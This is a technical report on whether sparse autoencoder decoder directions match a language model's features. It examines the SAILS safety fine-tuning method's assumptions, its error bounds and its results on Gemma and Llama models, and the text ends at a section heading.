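# Whether sparse autoencoder decoder directions match a model's features closely enough for safety claims

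## What a decoder direction is and what it is supposed to match

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, most often a language model. It rebuilds each snapshot of that activity as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned collection. The vectors in this collection are the SAE's decoder directions. SAEs are a common tool of mechanistic interpretability, which studies how a network's internal mechanisms relate to its behaviour. By mid-2024, they worked on models with billions of parameters, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Much of the interest in SAEs comes from the hope that each decoder direction matches something the model itself represents, such as a topic, a grammatical role or the harmfulness of a request. Some safety work depends directly on this match. For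 example, SAILS, a fine-tuning method from December 2025, has a proven guarantee that assumes the match is good.

### Activations, features and superposition

A language model turns text into lists of numbers and passes them from layer to layer. The list at one layer for one piece of text is called an activation. It has a fixed number of entries $n$, often in the thousands, so we can treat it as an arrow $a$ in $n$-dimensional space.

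The usual assumption about these arrows is the linear representation hypothesis. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, put it this way: the activation decomposes into separately understandable features, and each feature has its own direction. If feature $i$ is present with strength $x_i$ and has direction $w_i$, then

$$a = x_1 w_1 + x_2 w_2 + x_3 w_3 + \dots$$

Whether a text discusses tennis is a complicated function of its words, but once the network has computed the answer, it represents that answer linearly, as some amount of one fixed direction. The best-known evidence for linear representation comes from word embeddings, where the vector for "king" minus the vector for "man" plus the vector for "woman" is close to the vector for "queen".

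One might expect a space with $n$ dimensions to hold only $n$ features, since it has room for only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions. Superposition is the storing of more features than that, along directions that are not all perpendicular. The smallest interesting case is three features in a plane. If they matter equally and are equally rare, the best arrangement is an equilateral triangle, with three arrows of length 1 pointing 120 degrees apart:

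$$w_1 = (1,\ 0), \qquad w_2 = \left(-\tfrac12,\ \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \qquad w_3 = \left(-\tfrac12,\ -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

If only the first feature is active, at strength 1, taking the inner product of the activation with each feature's direction gives readings of 1, −½ and −½. The two wrong readings are interference, and because they are negative, a function that sets negative numbers to zero removes them. If the first two features are active together at the same strength, their readings drop to ½ each. If all three are, their directions cancel and the activation is zero, so no feature can be read. The scheme works only if features seldom occur together, which is why superposition occurs with sparse features. Elhage and colleagues found this dependence on sparsity when they trained small networks to represent five features in two dimensions. When features were usually active,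 the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

A high-dimensional space can hold far more almost perpendicular directions than a plane, because their number grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built an artificial dataset with 16,384 feature directions in 768 dimensions, and the absolute cosine between a direction and its closest neighbour averaged only about 0.15. They estimate that a billion features in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model, would overlap to a similar degree.

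### The autoencoder and its loss

If a model stores its features in superposition, no choice of $n$ axes can separate them. An SAE therefore uses many more directions than dimensions and requires that only a few take part at a time. It has two halves:

$$h = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(a - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat a = W_{\text{dec}}\,h + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder on the left turns the activation $a$ into a code $h$ with $m$ entries, nearly all zero. The decoder on the right turns the code back into an approximation $\hat a$. The $b$ terms are learned offsets, and $\sigma$ is the function that makes the code sparse. Each entry $h_j$ is the strength of one latent, a learned unit with its own row of $W_{\text{enc}}$, which is used to compute $h_j$, and its own column $d_j$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$. Latent $j$ adds $h_j d_j$ to the reconstruction. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026)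 and others call the column $d_j$ the decoder direction. Its length carries no information, since doubling $d_j$ and halving $h_j$ gives the same reconstruction, so researchers usually rescale every column to length 1.

Training adjusts the weights to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \|a - \hat a\|^2 + \lambda\, S(h)$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. $S$ penalises codes with too much activity, and $\lambda$ sets how much that counts. (Some versions add a term that keeps latents from falling permanently silent.) The main types of SAE differ in how they enforce sparsity:

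- ReLU SAEs set negative values to zero and penalise the sum of the activations, the L1 norm, which also shrinks the activations that survive.
- TopK SAEs, as in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), keep the $k$ largest latents on each input and zero the rest, so the penalty disappears from the loss.
- BatchTopK SAEs, from *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), spread the budget over a whole batch, so a complicated input can use more latents than a simple one; at inference a threshold replaces the ranking.
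- JumpReLU SAEs learn a threshold for each latent, below which it outputs zero, and penalise the number of active latents, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes.
- Matryoshka SAEs usually keep the BatchTopK rule and require nested portions of the dictionary (the first $m_1$ latents, the first $m_2$, and so on) to reconstruct the activation on their own.

L0 measures the autoencoder's sparsity as the average number of latents active on one input. Explained variance measures its reconstruction accuracy as the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures, where 1 means a perfect copy.

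This loss does not include the feature directions $w_i$, because nobody knows them. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, their survey of 138 studies, that the objective rewards reconstruction and sparsity, and that recovering a particular underlying structure is a separate endpoint. A sparse autoencoder can therefore reconstruct activations well but recover that structure poorly.

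A construction in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) makes the gap concrete. Suppose every activation lies along a single direction $v$, so that $a = cv$ for some number $c$. The obvious dictionary contains $v$ and $-v$ and uses one latent at a time. But take any direction $u$ perpendicular to $v$, pick an angle $\theta$, and define

$$d_+ = \cos\theta\, v + \sin\theta\, u, \qquad d_- = \cos\theta\, v - \sin\theta\, u$$

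Adding the two vectors cancels the $u$ parts and leaves $2\cos\theta\, v$. For positive $c$, both latents active at strength $c/(2\cos\theta)$ therefore reconstruct $cv$ exactly, and the negatives of the two vectors handle negative $c$. At $\theta = 80°$, each decoder direction has a cosine of only 0.17 with $v$. Another training run on the same data could find a different perpendicular direction $u'$ and produce another perfect dictionary whose members are nearly perpendicular to all of the first one's. The loss of a TopK SAE with $k = 2$ doesn't favor the obvious dictionary, because it has no penalty for using a second latent.

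The best reason to expect a match is a family of uniqueness theorems. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) prove a recent one in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that every activation is exactly a sum of at most $K$ out of $M$ directions, that no combination of up to $2K$ of those directions comes close to cancelling, and that the inputs cover every set of $K$ features with enough variety. Then no other dictionary of the same size and sparsity fits the activations, and neither does any dictionary that uses fewer directions per input. A dictionary with fewer than $M$ directions can fit only if it uses at least $2K$ of them on some inputs. The theorem doesn't rule out the skewed dictionary above, because that dictionary uses two latents where one would do.

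The theorem applies to exact descriptions, but a trained SAE is an approximate one, usually with far fewer latents than the model has features. The richness condition also matters, because if two features always occur together in the data, no method can use that data to tell their directions apart. The theorem does not show that real models have the kind of features it assumes. Peng and colleagues remark that its conclusion is so strong that one could read it as evidence against the linear representation hypothesis.

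### Measuring the match

Decoder alignment is how closely a decoder direction matches the direction of the feature it is taken to represent. It is unrelated to alignment in the sense of training a model to refuse harmful requests, which this report calls safety training. It also differs from encoder-decoder agreement, the inner product between a latent's encoder and decoder vectors. Computing that agreement takes only the SAE's weights, while measuring decoder alignment also requires the feature's direction.

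The standard measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

$$\cos(d, w) = \frac{d \cdot w}{\|d\|\,\|w\|}$$

It is 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. Mathematical guarantees tend to use distance instead, and for vectors of length 1 the conversion is short. Expanding the square gives $\|d - w\|^2 = \|d\|^2 + \|w\|^2 - 2\,d\cdot w = 2 - 2\cos(d, w)$, so

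$$\|d - w\| = \sqrt{2 - 2\cos(d, w)}$$

| Cosine | Angle | Distance | Share of squared length off the feature's line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 0 | 0% |
| 0.99 | 8° | 0.14 | 2% |
| 0.95 | 18° | 0.32 | 10% |
| 0.9 | 26° | 0.45 | 19% |
| 0.8 | 37° | 0.63 | 36% |
| 0.7 | 46° | 0.77 | 51% |
| 0.5 | 60° | 1 | 75% |
| 0 | 90° | 1.41 | 100% |

Two unit-length directions with a cosine of 0.9 are 0.45 apart, about a third of the 1.41 between unrelated directions, so a cosine of 0.9 is not a 90% match. Distance rises steeply as the cosine drops below 1, and is already 0.14 at a cosine of 0.99.

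Latents come in arbitrary order, so to score a whole dictionary, one first has to match latents to features. Nearest-neighbour matching pairs each latent with the feature with which it has the highest cosine, and several latents may be paired with the same feature. One-to-one matching doesn't allow sharing and uses the pairing with the highest total cosine, usually found with the Hungarian algorithm. Suppose one latent has cosines of 0.9 and 0.2 with features A and B, and another has 0.8 and 0.3. Nearest-neighbour matching pairs both latents with A, which gives an average of 0.85. One-to-one matching pairs the first latent with A and the second with B, which gives an average of 0.6.

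In practice the two rules often agree. Researchers use the same rules to compare two SAEs, with the second SAE's latents in place of the features. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that switching the rule left the set of matched latents almost unchanged (an overlap of 0.978, where 1 means identical sets). In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), nearest-neighbour cosines were only slightly higher than one-to-one cosines.

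The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) is the average absolute cosine under the best one-to-one matching:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{\min(m, M)}\ \max_{\text{pairings}} \sum_{(j,i)} |\cos(d_j, w_i)|$$

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, adopted a measure from independent component analysis, an older method for separating mixed signals. They use it to compare a learned dictionary with the true feature directions, when those are known, and to compare the dictionaries from two separate training runs. The second comparison doesn't require knowing the true directions, but it measures agreement between SAEs and so provides only indirect evidence about the model.

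Some properties of MCC are easy to miss. The sum runs over the smaller of the two dictionaries, so an SAE with 4,096 latents could score a perfect 1 on data with 16,384 features and leave 12,288 of them without any latent. An average of 0.8 might mean that every pair sits at 0.8, or that four fifths match exactly and the rest not at all. And the absolute value counts a latent that points exactly the wrong way as a perfect match. (For a method that only needs the line on which a feature lies, this does no harm. For one that adds the direction to an activation, it does.)

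A latent's best match in another SAE can still be a poor match. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that matching two SAEs by their encoder vectors and by their decoder vectors can produce the same pairs even when few of those pairs have high cosine similarity.

Cosine similarity between decoder directions is only one measure of whether two latents are the same. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov et al., 2026) compares it with similarity of activation (whether two latents are active on the same inputs) and of causal effect (whether removing them changes the model's output in the same way). The paper proves that decoder and activation similarity do not constrain each other, even when both SAEs reconstruct perfectly. Two latents can have the same decoder direction and never be active together, or have perpendicular directions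 and always be active together. Two perpendicular directions can even have the same effect on the output, if the later layers map both to the same place.

### What "true feature" can mean

All of these formulas use $w_i$ without defining a feature. Elhage and colleagues admitted to having trouble defining the term. Counting any function of the input as a feature is too broad, because it would include "cat plus car", which looks like a mixture of two features, "cat" and "car". Restricting the term to properties that people understand would exclude anything a model has discovered that people have not. The paper settled for a loose definition of features as properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. Work on SAEs uses at least three other, more concrete definitions.

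In synthetic data, the true features are the directions used to generate the data. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso draw a list of random unit vectors, then make each data point by choosing at random which vectors are active and how strongly, and adding them up. They can therefore compute the cosine between a latent's decoder direction and a true feature directly. Language models have no such list of known features, which they give as a main reason for building their benchmark.

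A true feature can also be a variable the model uses in its computation, meaning that some later part of the network takes it as input and changing it changes the output as its meaning would lead us to expect. Most safety claims require features in this sense. Researchers can test for such a variable by intervening on the activation. A successful intervention is evidence about what the edit does, but Lamsiyah and colleagues caution that explaining the unmodified computation requires further evidence.

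The forum post *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features learned by SAEs?* makes a stricter proposal, that features should be a property of the weights and recognisable without the dataset. This holds in the toy models of superposition, where the columns of the weight matrix are the feature directions. In one of the post's hypotheticals, a model is trained on text without Wikipedia, and an SAE is trained on that model's activations over text with Wikipedia. The SAE may well find a latent for Wikipedia's citation syntax because it helps to compress the activations, even though the model never learned a dedicated direction for it. In a second hypothetical, an SAE trained on games of Civilization and Risk finds a "strategic deception" direction, while the model uses a broader "power dynamics" feature. A monitor built on the SAE's direction would miss deception that arises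 from the broader feature in other settings. The post proposes mixing five real latents with five made-up ones of similar properties and testing whether anyone can pick out the real ones without the dataset.

Of these meanings, only the synthetic one lets researchers measure decoder alignment directly. For a language model, they must rely on indirect tests, such as agreement between training runs, comparison with directions found from labelled examples, and interventions. Each can provide evidence against a match, but none provides the list of $w_i$ that the formulas require.

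It is also easy to mistake evidence about something else for evidence about recovery. Recovery asks whether a decoder direction lies close to a true feature's direction. Interpretability asks whether a description of the latent predicts, on new text, when it will be active or what it will do. Usefulness asks whether the latent helps with a task, such as filtering harmful requests. (Lamsiyah and colleagues separate out a further property, mechanistic faithfulness, for claims that an explanation identifies computations the model really uses.)

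Suppose a model has two perpendicular features, one for weapons and one for requests for instructions, and an SAE has a single latent halfway between them. The description "asks how to build a weapon" might predict the latent's activity very well, and a filter that uses the latent might catch most of the requests it should. But the latent's cosine with either feature is 0.71, a distance of 0.77, so it recovers neither feature well if the model keeps them separate. However, Elhage and colleagues found that a toy network with two correlated features and room for only one stores their blend, $(w_1 + w_2)/\sqrt2$. If the language model merged its two features in this way, the halfway latent would match the model's own direction exactly.

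## The fine-tuning guarantee that assumes decoder alignment

SAILS (Safety Alignment via Interpretable Low-rank Subspace) is a method for training a language model to refuse harmful requests. Its mathematical guarantee assumes good decoder alignment. Wang, Ma and colleagues introduced the method in a preprint, *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation*, on 29 December 2025. The version they published under the same title at the July 2026 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) has the same theorems and compares SAILS with more alternatives.

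SAILS builds on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap form of fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning changes every weight in the model. LoRA freezes each original weight matrix $W_0$ and learns a small correction to it:

$$W_0 + BA$$

Here $B$ has $r$ columns and $A$ has $r$ rows, where $r$ is a small number such as 16. For an input $x$, the adapter adds $B(Ax)$ to the output, and this added term is always a combination of the columns of $B$. So $B$ determines the directions the adapter can write to, and $A$ determines which inputs trigger them. Standard LoRA starts with a random $A$ and a $B$ full of zeros, so it has to learn useful directions for $B$ from scratch.

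Wang and colleagues argue that this search works poorly in safety training. Earlier studies found that refusal depends on only a few directions in activation space, so a low-rank method should work well, but LoRA tended to do worse on safety than full fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues attribute this to superposition, in which directions for refusal and harm overlap with directions for unrelated concepts, so training may settle on a poor mixture. They propose taking the directions from an SAE's decoder before training starts.

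### From latents to the matrix B

At each chosen layer, the procedure is:

1. Run the model on safe responses (such as refusals) and unsafe ones (harmful completions), and record how active each latent is.
2. Compute each latent's average activity on the two sets, rank the latents by the absolute difference, and keep the top 30%.
3. Look up the decoder directions $d_j$ of these latents.
4. Apply principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular axes that capture most of the squared length of the $d_j$. Keep enough axes to capture 80% of it. A QR decomposition, a standard way to produce perpendicular unit vectors, then gives a basis $u_1, u_2, \dots$
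5. Set $B = 0.1 \times [u_1, \dots, u_{16}]$, with zeros in any columns left over, and train $A$ and $B$ as usual.

The axes from PCA are already perpendicular, so the QR step doesn't change what they span. The step does supply a basis for the remaining dimensions, which an optional penalty uses to discourage activations from leaving the safety subspace. The main results omit this penalty because the safety rate on Gemma-2-2B was 95.2% with it and 96.8% without it.

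Decoder directions belong to the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. They make sense as columns of $B$ only if the adapted matrix writes there. The ACL version lists the attention output projection, which does, as the target. (The preprint also describes adapters on the query, key and value projections, which write elsewhere.)

SAILS uses SAEs that others have already trained. Wang and colleagues report that it takes about 2.1 hours on a single GPU for Gemma-2-9B, compared with 50 to 200 hours for conventional instruction tuning with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Training the SAE takes around 1,000 hours, but many projects can use the same SAE.

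### The four assumptions

The proof starts from the linear picture of features, with noise added:

$$a = Ws + \xi$$

The matrix $W$ has one column $w_i$ for each of the model's $M$ features, $s$ lists their strengths, none of them negative, and $\xi$ is noise. (Wang and colleagues write this as $h = Ws + \xi$ and use $a$ for the SAE's code, the reverse of the letters above.) The SAE's code has a similar form:

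$$h = Ds + e$$

The entry $D_{ji}$ is how strongly latent $j$ responds to feature $i$, and $e$ is an error term. A real encoder has thresholds, so it is not linear in the features, and $e$ must include the difference.

The inputs fall into a safe class and an unsafe class. Let $\Delta_i$ be the absolute difference between the two classes in the average strength of feature $i$, and let $T$ be the set of features that differ. There are $r \geq 2$ of them, and the safety subspace $S$ is the span of their directions $w_i$. The appendix of the ACL version states four assumptions:

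- Class separation: $\Delta_i \geq \delta > 0$ for every feature in $T$, and $\Delta_i = 0$ exactly for every other feature.
- Monosemanticity: each feature $i$ has its own latent $k_i$, which responds to it with strength at least $D_{\min} > 0$. The squares of a latent's responses to all other features (its cross-talk) add up to at most $\epsilon^2/r$, and no entry of $e$ exceeds $\eta$ in size.
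- Non-degeneracy: the safety features' directions are linearly independent. If $U$ is the matrix that has them as columns, its smallest singular value is at least $\sigma_0 > 0$.
- Decoder alignment: the decoder direction of each safety feature's latent satisfies $d_{k_i} = w_i + \nu_i$, where the error vector $\nu_i$ has length at most $\nu$.

Class separation is a stronger assumption than it looks, because refusals and harmful completions also differ in length, tone and grammar, and any feature that differs between the classes belongs to $T$ whether or not it relates to safety. In the preprint, Wang and colleagues had a small language model, Qwen-2.5-7B, classify automatically generated descriptions of the selected latents. About 35% related to safety, compared with under 5% of randomly chosen latents. The selection does much better than chance, but by these descriptions most of the selected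 latents are unrelated to safety.

The proof requires less than literal monosemanticity, which would need at least as many latents as features. Each safety feature must have a separate latent, and all the remaining latents must respond only weakly to the safety features. Several unrelated features can share a latent without affecting the argument.

$\sigma_0$ measures how far the safety directions are from being redundant. It can be as large as 1 for perpendicular unit vectors, and it approaches 0 as one direction approaches a linear combination of the others. For two unit vectors with cosine $c$, the smallest singular value is $\sqrt{1-|c|}$, which is 0.71 at a cosine of 0.5 and 0.32 at 0.9.

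The main text treats decoder alignment as one part of monosemanticity, while the appendix makes it a separate assumption. The appendix's treatment is better because monosemanticity is about when a latent is active, and decoder alignment is about the direction it writes. Monosemanticity doesn't guarantee decoder alignment, as the result of Suvorikova and colleagues implies. A latent could respond only to harmful requests and still have a large $\nu$. For unit vectors, $\nu$ is the distance between the decoder direction and the feature direction, which is 0.32 at a cosine of 0.95.

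### Why one mean difference is not enough

The theorems compare two estimates of $S$ by their subspace recovery error. If $P_S$ is the matrix that projects onto $S$ and $P_{\hat S}$ the one that projects onto the estimate $\hat S$, the error is

$$E = \|P_{\hat S} - P_S\|_F$$

where the Frobenius norm $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Two lines at an angle $\theta$ have an error of $\sqrt2 \sin\theta$, which runs from 0 for the same line to 1.41 for perpendicular ones.

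The simpler estimate uses no SAE. It takes the average activation on safe inputs, subtracts the average on unsafe inputs, and returns the line through the resulting vector $g$. Noise averages out, and features outside $T$ have the same average in both classes, so only safety features remain:

$$g = \sum_{i \in T} w_i\,\big(\mu_i^{(1)} - \mu_i^{(2)}\big)$$

Here $\mu_i^{(1)}$ and $\mu_i^{(2)}$ are the average strengths of feature $i$ in the two classes. The vector $g$ lies inside $S$, so projecting it onto $S$ leaves it unchanged. To get the error, we use two facts about projections: applying one twice is the same as applying it once, and its trace (the sum of its diagonal entries) equals the dimension of its subspace. Expanding the square gives

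$$E^2 = \text{tr}(P_{\hat S}) + \text{tr}(P_S) - 2\,\text{tr}(P_{\hat S}P_S)$$

The first trace is 1, because the estimate is a line, and the second is $r$. Since $P_{\hat S} = gg^\top/\|g\|^2$, the last trace is $g^\top P_S\, g/\|g\|^2 = 1$. The total is $1 + r - 2$, so

$$E = \sqrt{r-1}$$

For 16 safety features that is 3.87, and more data doesn't reduce it.

Wang and colleagues call this an irreducible floor for direct identification, and conclude from it that disentangling the features is necessary. But the proof doesn't use superposition, and the error would be the same if every feature had its own perpendicular axis. The error comes from using one vector to estimate an $r$-dimensional space. By the same trace formula, any estimate with $p < r$ dimensions has an error of at least $\sqrt{r-p}$.

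A direct method can also use more than one vector. Suppose we had $r$ contrasts, perhaps one for each category of harm, and only safety features differed in any of them. Each contrast would give a vector in $S$, and if the $r$ vectors were linearly independent, they would span $S$ exactly, without an SAE. The theorem doesn't describe LoRA either, because a rank-16 adapter learns 16 directions.

### The bound for the SAE's subspace

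The SAE-based estimate first decides which latents belong to safety features and then takes the span of their decoder directions. A lemma covers the selection. Consider the difference between the two classes in a latent's average activity. For the latent of a safety feature, this is at least $D_{\min}\delta$ from its own feature, minus whatever cross-talk and encoder error can cancel. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, cross-talk from the other $r-1$ safety features is at most $\frac{\epsilon}{\sqrt r}\cdot\sqrt{r-1}\,\Delta_{\max}$, where $\Delta_{\max}$ is the largest class difference of any feature. The encoder error contributes at most $\eta$ in each class. The difference is therefore at least

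$$D_{\min}\delta - \epsilon\sqrt{\tfrac{r-1}{r}}\,\Delta_{\max} - 2\eta$$

Any other latent can show a difference only through cross-talk and error, and the same inequality limits that difference to $\epsilon\Delta_{\max} + 2\eta$. If the lower limit for safety latents exceeds this upper limit, any threshold between the two selects exactly the safety latents.

The weakest safety feature mostly determines how demanding this is. For $r = 16$, $D_{\min} = 1$, $\Delta_{\max} = 1$ and $\eta = 0.05$, $\epsilon$ can be as large as 0.41 if all safety features separate the classes equally well. The square root of a latent's summed squared cross-talk must then stay below about 0.10, a tenth of its response to its own feature. If one safety feature separates the classes only a quarter as well as the best one, this cross-talk limit falls to about 0.006.

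Once the selection is right, the estimate is the span of the vectors $w_i + \nu_i$. Let $U$ be the matrix whose columns are the true directions $w_i$, and let $\hat U = U + N$, where the columns of $N$ are the error vectors $\nu_i$. Since $N$ has $r$ columns of length at most $\nu$, we have $\|N\|_F \leq \sqrt r\,\nu$. We still need to determine how far the span of a matrix's columns moves when the columns move a little, which is a standard question in matrix perturbation theory.

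The answer takes a few lines. Write $P$ and $\hat P$ for the projections onto the spans of $U$ and $\hat U$. Their difference splits into two parts:

$$P - \hat P = (I - \hat P)P - \hat P(I - P)$$

The first part is whatever the estimate misses of the true subspace. With $U^+$ as the pseudoinverse of $U$, we have $P = UU^+ = (\hat U - N)U^+$. Since $I - \hat P$ sends every column of $\hat U$ to zero, the first part equals $-(I-\hat P)NU^+$. Its norm is at most $\|N\|_F/\sigma_0$, because $U^+$ stretches vectors by at most $1/\sigma_0$. The second part works the same way with $U$ and $\hat U$ exchanged. The smallest singular value of $\hat U$ can be lower than that of $U$, but by no more than $\sqrt r\,\nu$, so the second part is at most $\|N\|_F/(\sigma_0 - \sqrt r\,\nu)$. Adding the two parts and rounding up gives the theorem:

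$$E \;\leq\; \frac{2\sqrt r\,\nu}{\sigma_0 - \sqrt r\,\nu} \qquad \text{if } \sqrt r\,\nu < \sigma_0$$

This bound can be tightened. The two parts have equal norm because both subspaces have dimension $r$, and the parts are perpendicular to each other as matrices. The error therefore equals $\sqrt2$ times the norm of the first part, and so is at most $\sqrt{2r}\,\nu/\sigma_0$.

The last theorem solves the published bound for $\nu$. To guarantee an error below some target $t$, it is enough that

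$$\nu < \frac{t\,\sigma_0}{\sqrt r\,(2+t)}$$

With 16 perpendicular features, for instance, the published bound beats the single mean-difference vector only if the cosines are about 0.99 or higher.

Wang and colleagues describe the error as "arbitrarily small", which is true in the sense that the bound goes to zero as $\nu$ does, but $\nu$ is an assumption about the SAE. The theorem shows how errors in individual decoder directions add up to an error in their span. It gives no reason to expect those errors to be small, or to shrink in a better SAE. Wang and colleagues never measure $\nu$, and couldn't have measured it directly for Gemma or Llama.

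The estimate in the theorem also differs from the one in the algorithm. The theorem concerns the span of $r$ decoder directions, one for each safety feature. SAILS keeps the top 30% of latents, which would be about 4,900 for a dictionary of 16,384. That is more than the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B's residual stream, so unless the selected directions are unusually concentrated, they span nearly the whole space.

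The 16 columns of $B$ therefore depend heavily on the PCA step, which the theorem leaves out. PCA gives every selected direction the same weight, whether its latent had the largest difference between safe and unsafe responses or barely made the top 30%. The leading axes are those that many decoder directions share, and they needn't be close to the safety subspace even if every decoder direction matches its feature perfectly. If the model has more than 16 safety features, using 16 columns also leaves an error of at least $\sqrt{r-16}$ when $\nu$ is zero.

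### Results on three models

Wang and colleagues tested SAILS on the base versions of Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They used public SAEs from Gemma Scope, which have about 16,000 latents each, and from Llama Scope, which have eight times as many latents as the model has dimensions.

The training data came from HH-RLHF, which includes conversations in which people tried to provoke an AI assistant into harmful answers. Wang and colleagues kept only conversations in which the attempt had failed and trained on 11,532 of them, plus 2,883 ordinary instruction examples to preserve general ability. All adapters had rank 16. SAILS used layers 5, 10, 15 and 20 on Gemma-2-2B, and layers 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 on the larger models.

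Another language model, Kimi-K2, graded the responses to held-out prompts on a scale from 1 (complete refusal) to 5 (full compliance). The safety rate is the share of responses graded 1 or 2. The capability score is the average accuracy on five standard benchmarks of reasoning and common sense.

| Method | Safety rate: Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Capability: Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
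|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.8% | 57.6% | 62.0% | 0.431 | 0.411 | 0.674 |
| Safety prompt only | 88.0% | 94.2% | 90.6% | 0.392 | 0.390 | 0.545 |
| Full fine-tuning | 89.2% | 92.2% | 92.8% | 0.321 | 0.313 | 0.339 |
| LoRA | 87.6% | 92.4% | 92.0% | 0.362 | 0.350 | 0.652 |
| PiSSA | 90.2% | 88.8% | 90.2% | 0.410 | 0.350 | 0.655 |
| RepBend | 93.4% | 93.0% | 90.2% | 0.333 | 0.356 | 0.650 |
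| SAILS | 96.8% | 99.6% | 99.2% | 0.366 | 0.404 | 0.670 |
| Developer's instruction-tuned version | 94.6% | 98.2% | 97.8% | 0.495 | 0.570 | 0.685 |

PiSSA starts the adapter from the main singular vectors of the model's weights, and RepBend trains the model's internal representations to separate safe from unsafe behaviour. The developers trained their instruction-tuned versions on much more data, so the capability scores of those versions aren't comparable with the rest.

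SAILS has the highest safety rate on all three models, 7 to 9 points above LoRA. The advantage holds on prompts from other sources. On HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories, the average harmfulness grade for Gemma-2-9B was 1.01 with SAILS and 1.54 with LoRA. GCG, an attack that searches for a string of text that breaks a model's refusals, succeeded 13.1% of the time with SAILS and 20.3% with LoRA.

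SAILS also does not seem to raise the safety rate just by refusing more of everything. XSTest contains harmless prompts that sound dangerous, and on Gemma-2-2B SAILS refused 23.6% of them, compared with 50.0% for LoRA and 31.6% for the original model. It also refused more of the unsafe prompts (93.0%, compared with 87.0% for LoRA).

Some of the safety rate may reflect confused replies, though. In one published example, the SAILS model answers a request for help with smuggling drugs by asking who the user's favourite superhero is. This reply is harmless but doesn't clearly refuse the request, and multiple-choice benchmarks would not show whether such replies are common. The capability results on Gemma-2-2B are also uncertain, because Wang and colleagues give 0.366 in the preprint's main table and 0.400 for the same configuration in an ablation. The lower figure is about the same as LoRA's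 0.362.

The results are stronger evidence that SAILS works than that the proposed explanation is right. According to that explanation, LoRA falls short of full fine-tuning because it has trouble finding the safety subspace. But the two differ by less than 2 points on every model, and LoRA is slightly ahead on Gemma-2-9B. SAILS also beats full fine-tuning by 6 to 8 points, even though full fine-tuning can write in any direction and doesn't have to find a small subspace. SAILS's starting point evidently helps, but the theorems don't explain why it helps this much.

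High safety rates are also weak evidence that the decoder directions match the model's features. No run started $B$ from random directions of the same size, and the columns of $B$ turned by 41 to 54 degrees on average during training. Wang and colleagues also amplified the selected latents, which gave evidence that those latents influence harmful output but did not determine $\nu$ either.

### Rank, layers and SAE width

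Wang and colleagues ran their ablations on Gemma-2-2B. The safety rate rose with adapter rank, from 86.2% at rank 1 to 91.4% at rank 2, 91.5% at rank 4, 92.2% at rank 8 and 96.8% at rank 16. At rank 32, the preprint gives 96.8% and the ACL version 92.4%. In both versions, the share of fully compliant responses rises from 2.6% to 6.6% at that rank.

They interpret the poor result at rank 1 as evidence of the $\sqrt{r-1}$ floor. But the rank-1 adapter starts from the first PCA axis of the decoder directions, whereas the theorem uses the mean-difference vector. An adapter with more columns also has more capacity wherever it starts, and the ablation doesn't include ordinary LoRA runs at the same ranks to separate the two effects.

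The results by layer are uneven:

| Layers with adapters | Safety rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 95.4% |
| 10 | 92.8% |
| 15 | 95.4% |
| 20 | 96.2% |
| 5 and 15 | 93.6% |
| 5 and 20 | 95.8% |
| 10 and 15 | 95.6% |
| 10 and 20 | 86.6% |
| 5, 10, 15 and 20 | 96.8% |
| All 26 | 92.4% |

According to Wang and colleagues, safe and unsafe responses hardly separate in the SAE's latents at layers 0 to 6 and separate almost completely at layers 15 to 23. If the method worked by finding safety directions, layer 5 should do much worse than layer 15, but the two have the same safety rate. Layers 10 and 20 together do worse than either one alone, and slightly worse than ordinary LoRA. (The ACL version leaves out layer 10 and all the pairs.)

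The safety rate was 96.8% with a Gemma Scope SAE of about 16,000 latents and 94.6% with a wider one of about 65,000. Wang and colleagues suggest the cause is feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary divides one concept among several correlated latents.

The 2.2-point difference may also be noise. Every safety rate in the main results is a multiple of 0.2 points, which is what 500 graded responses would produce. If there were 500, the difference is 11 responses, and each dictionary has one reported figure. The 30% rule also selects about 19,700 latents from the larger dictionary, four times as many as from the smaller one, so PCA starts from a very different set of directions. That could cause the drop even if the larger dictionary's decoder directions were closer to the model's features.

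## How close the directions must be for the guarantee to hold

The SAILS guarantee depends on $\nu$, the largest distance between a safety feature's direction and the decoder direction of its latent. Studies of SAEs usually report cosines instead, so comparing the guarantee with their results requires converting $\nu$ to a cosine. The required cosine is about 0.99 with the published bound and about 0.73 with the sharpest one. The figures below are calculated from the formulas, not measured on a language model.

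### The cosines that the published bound requires

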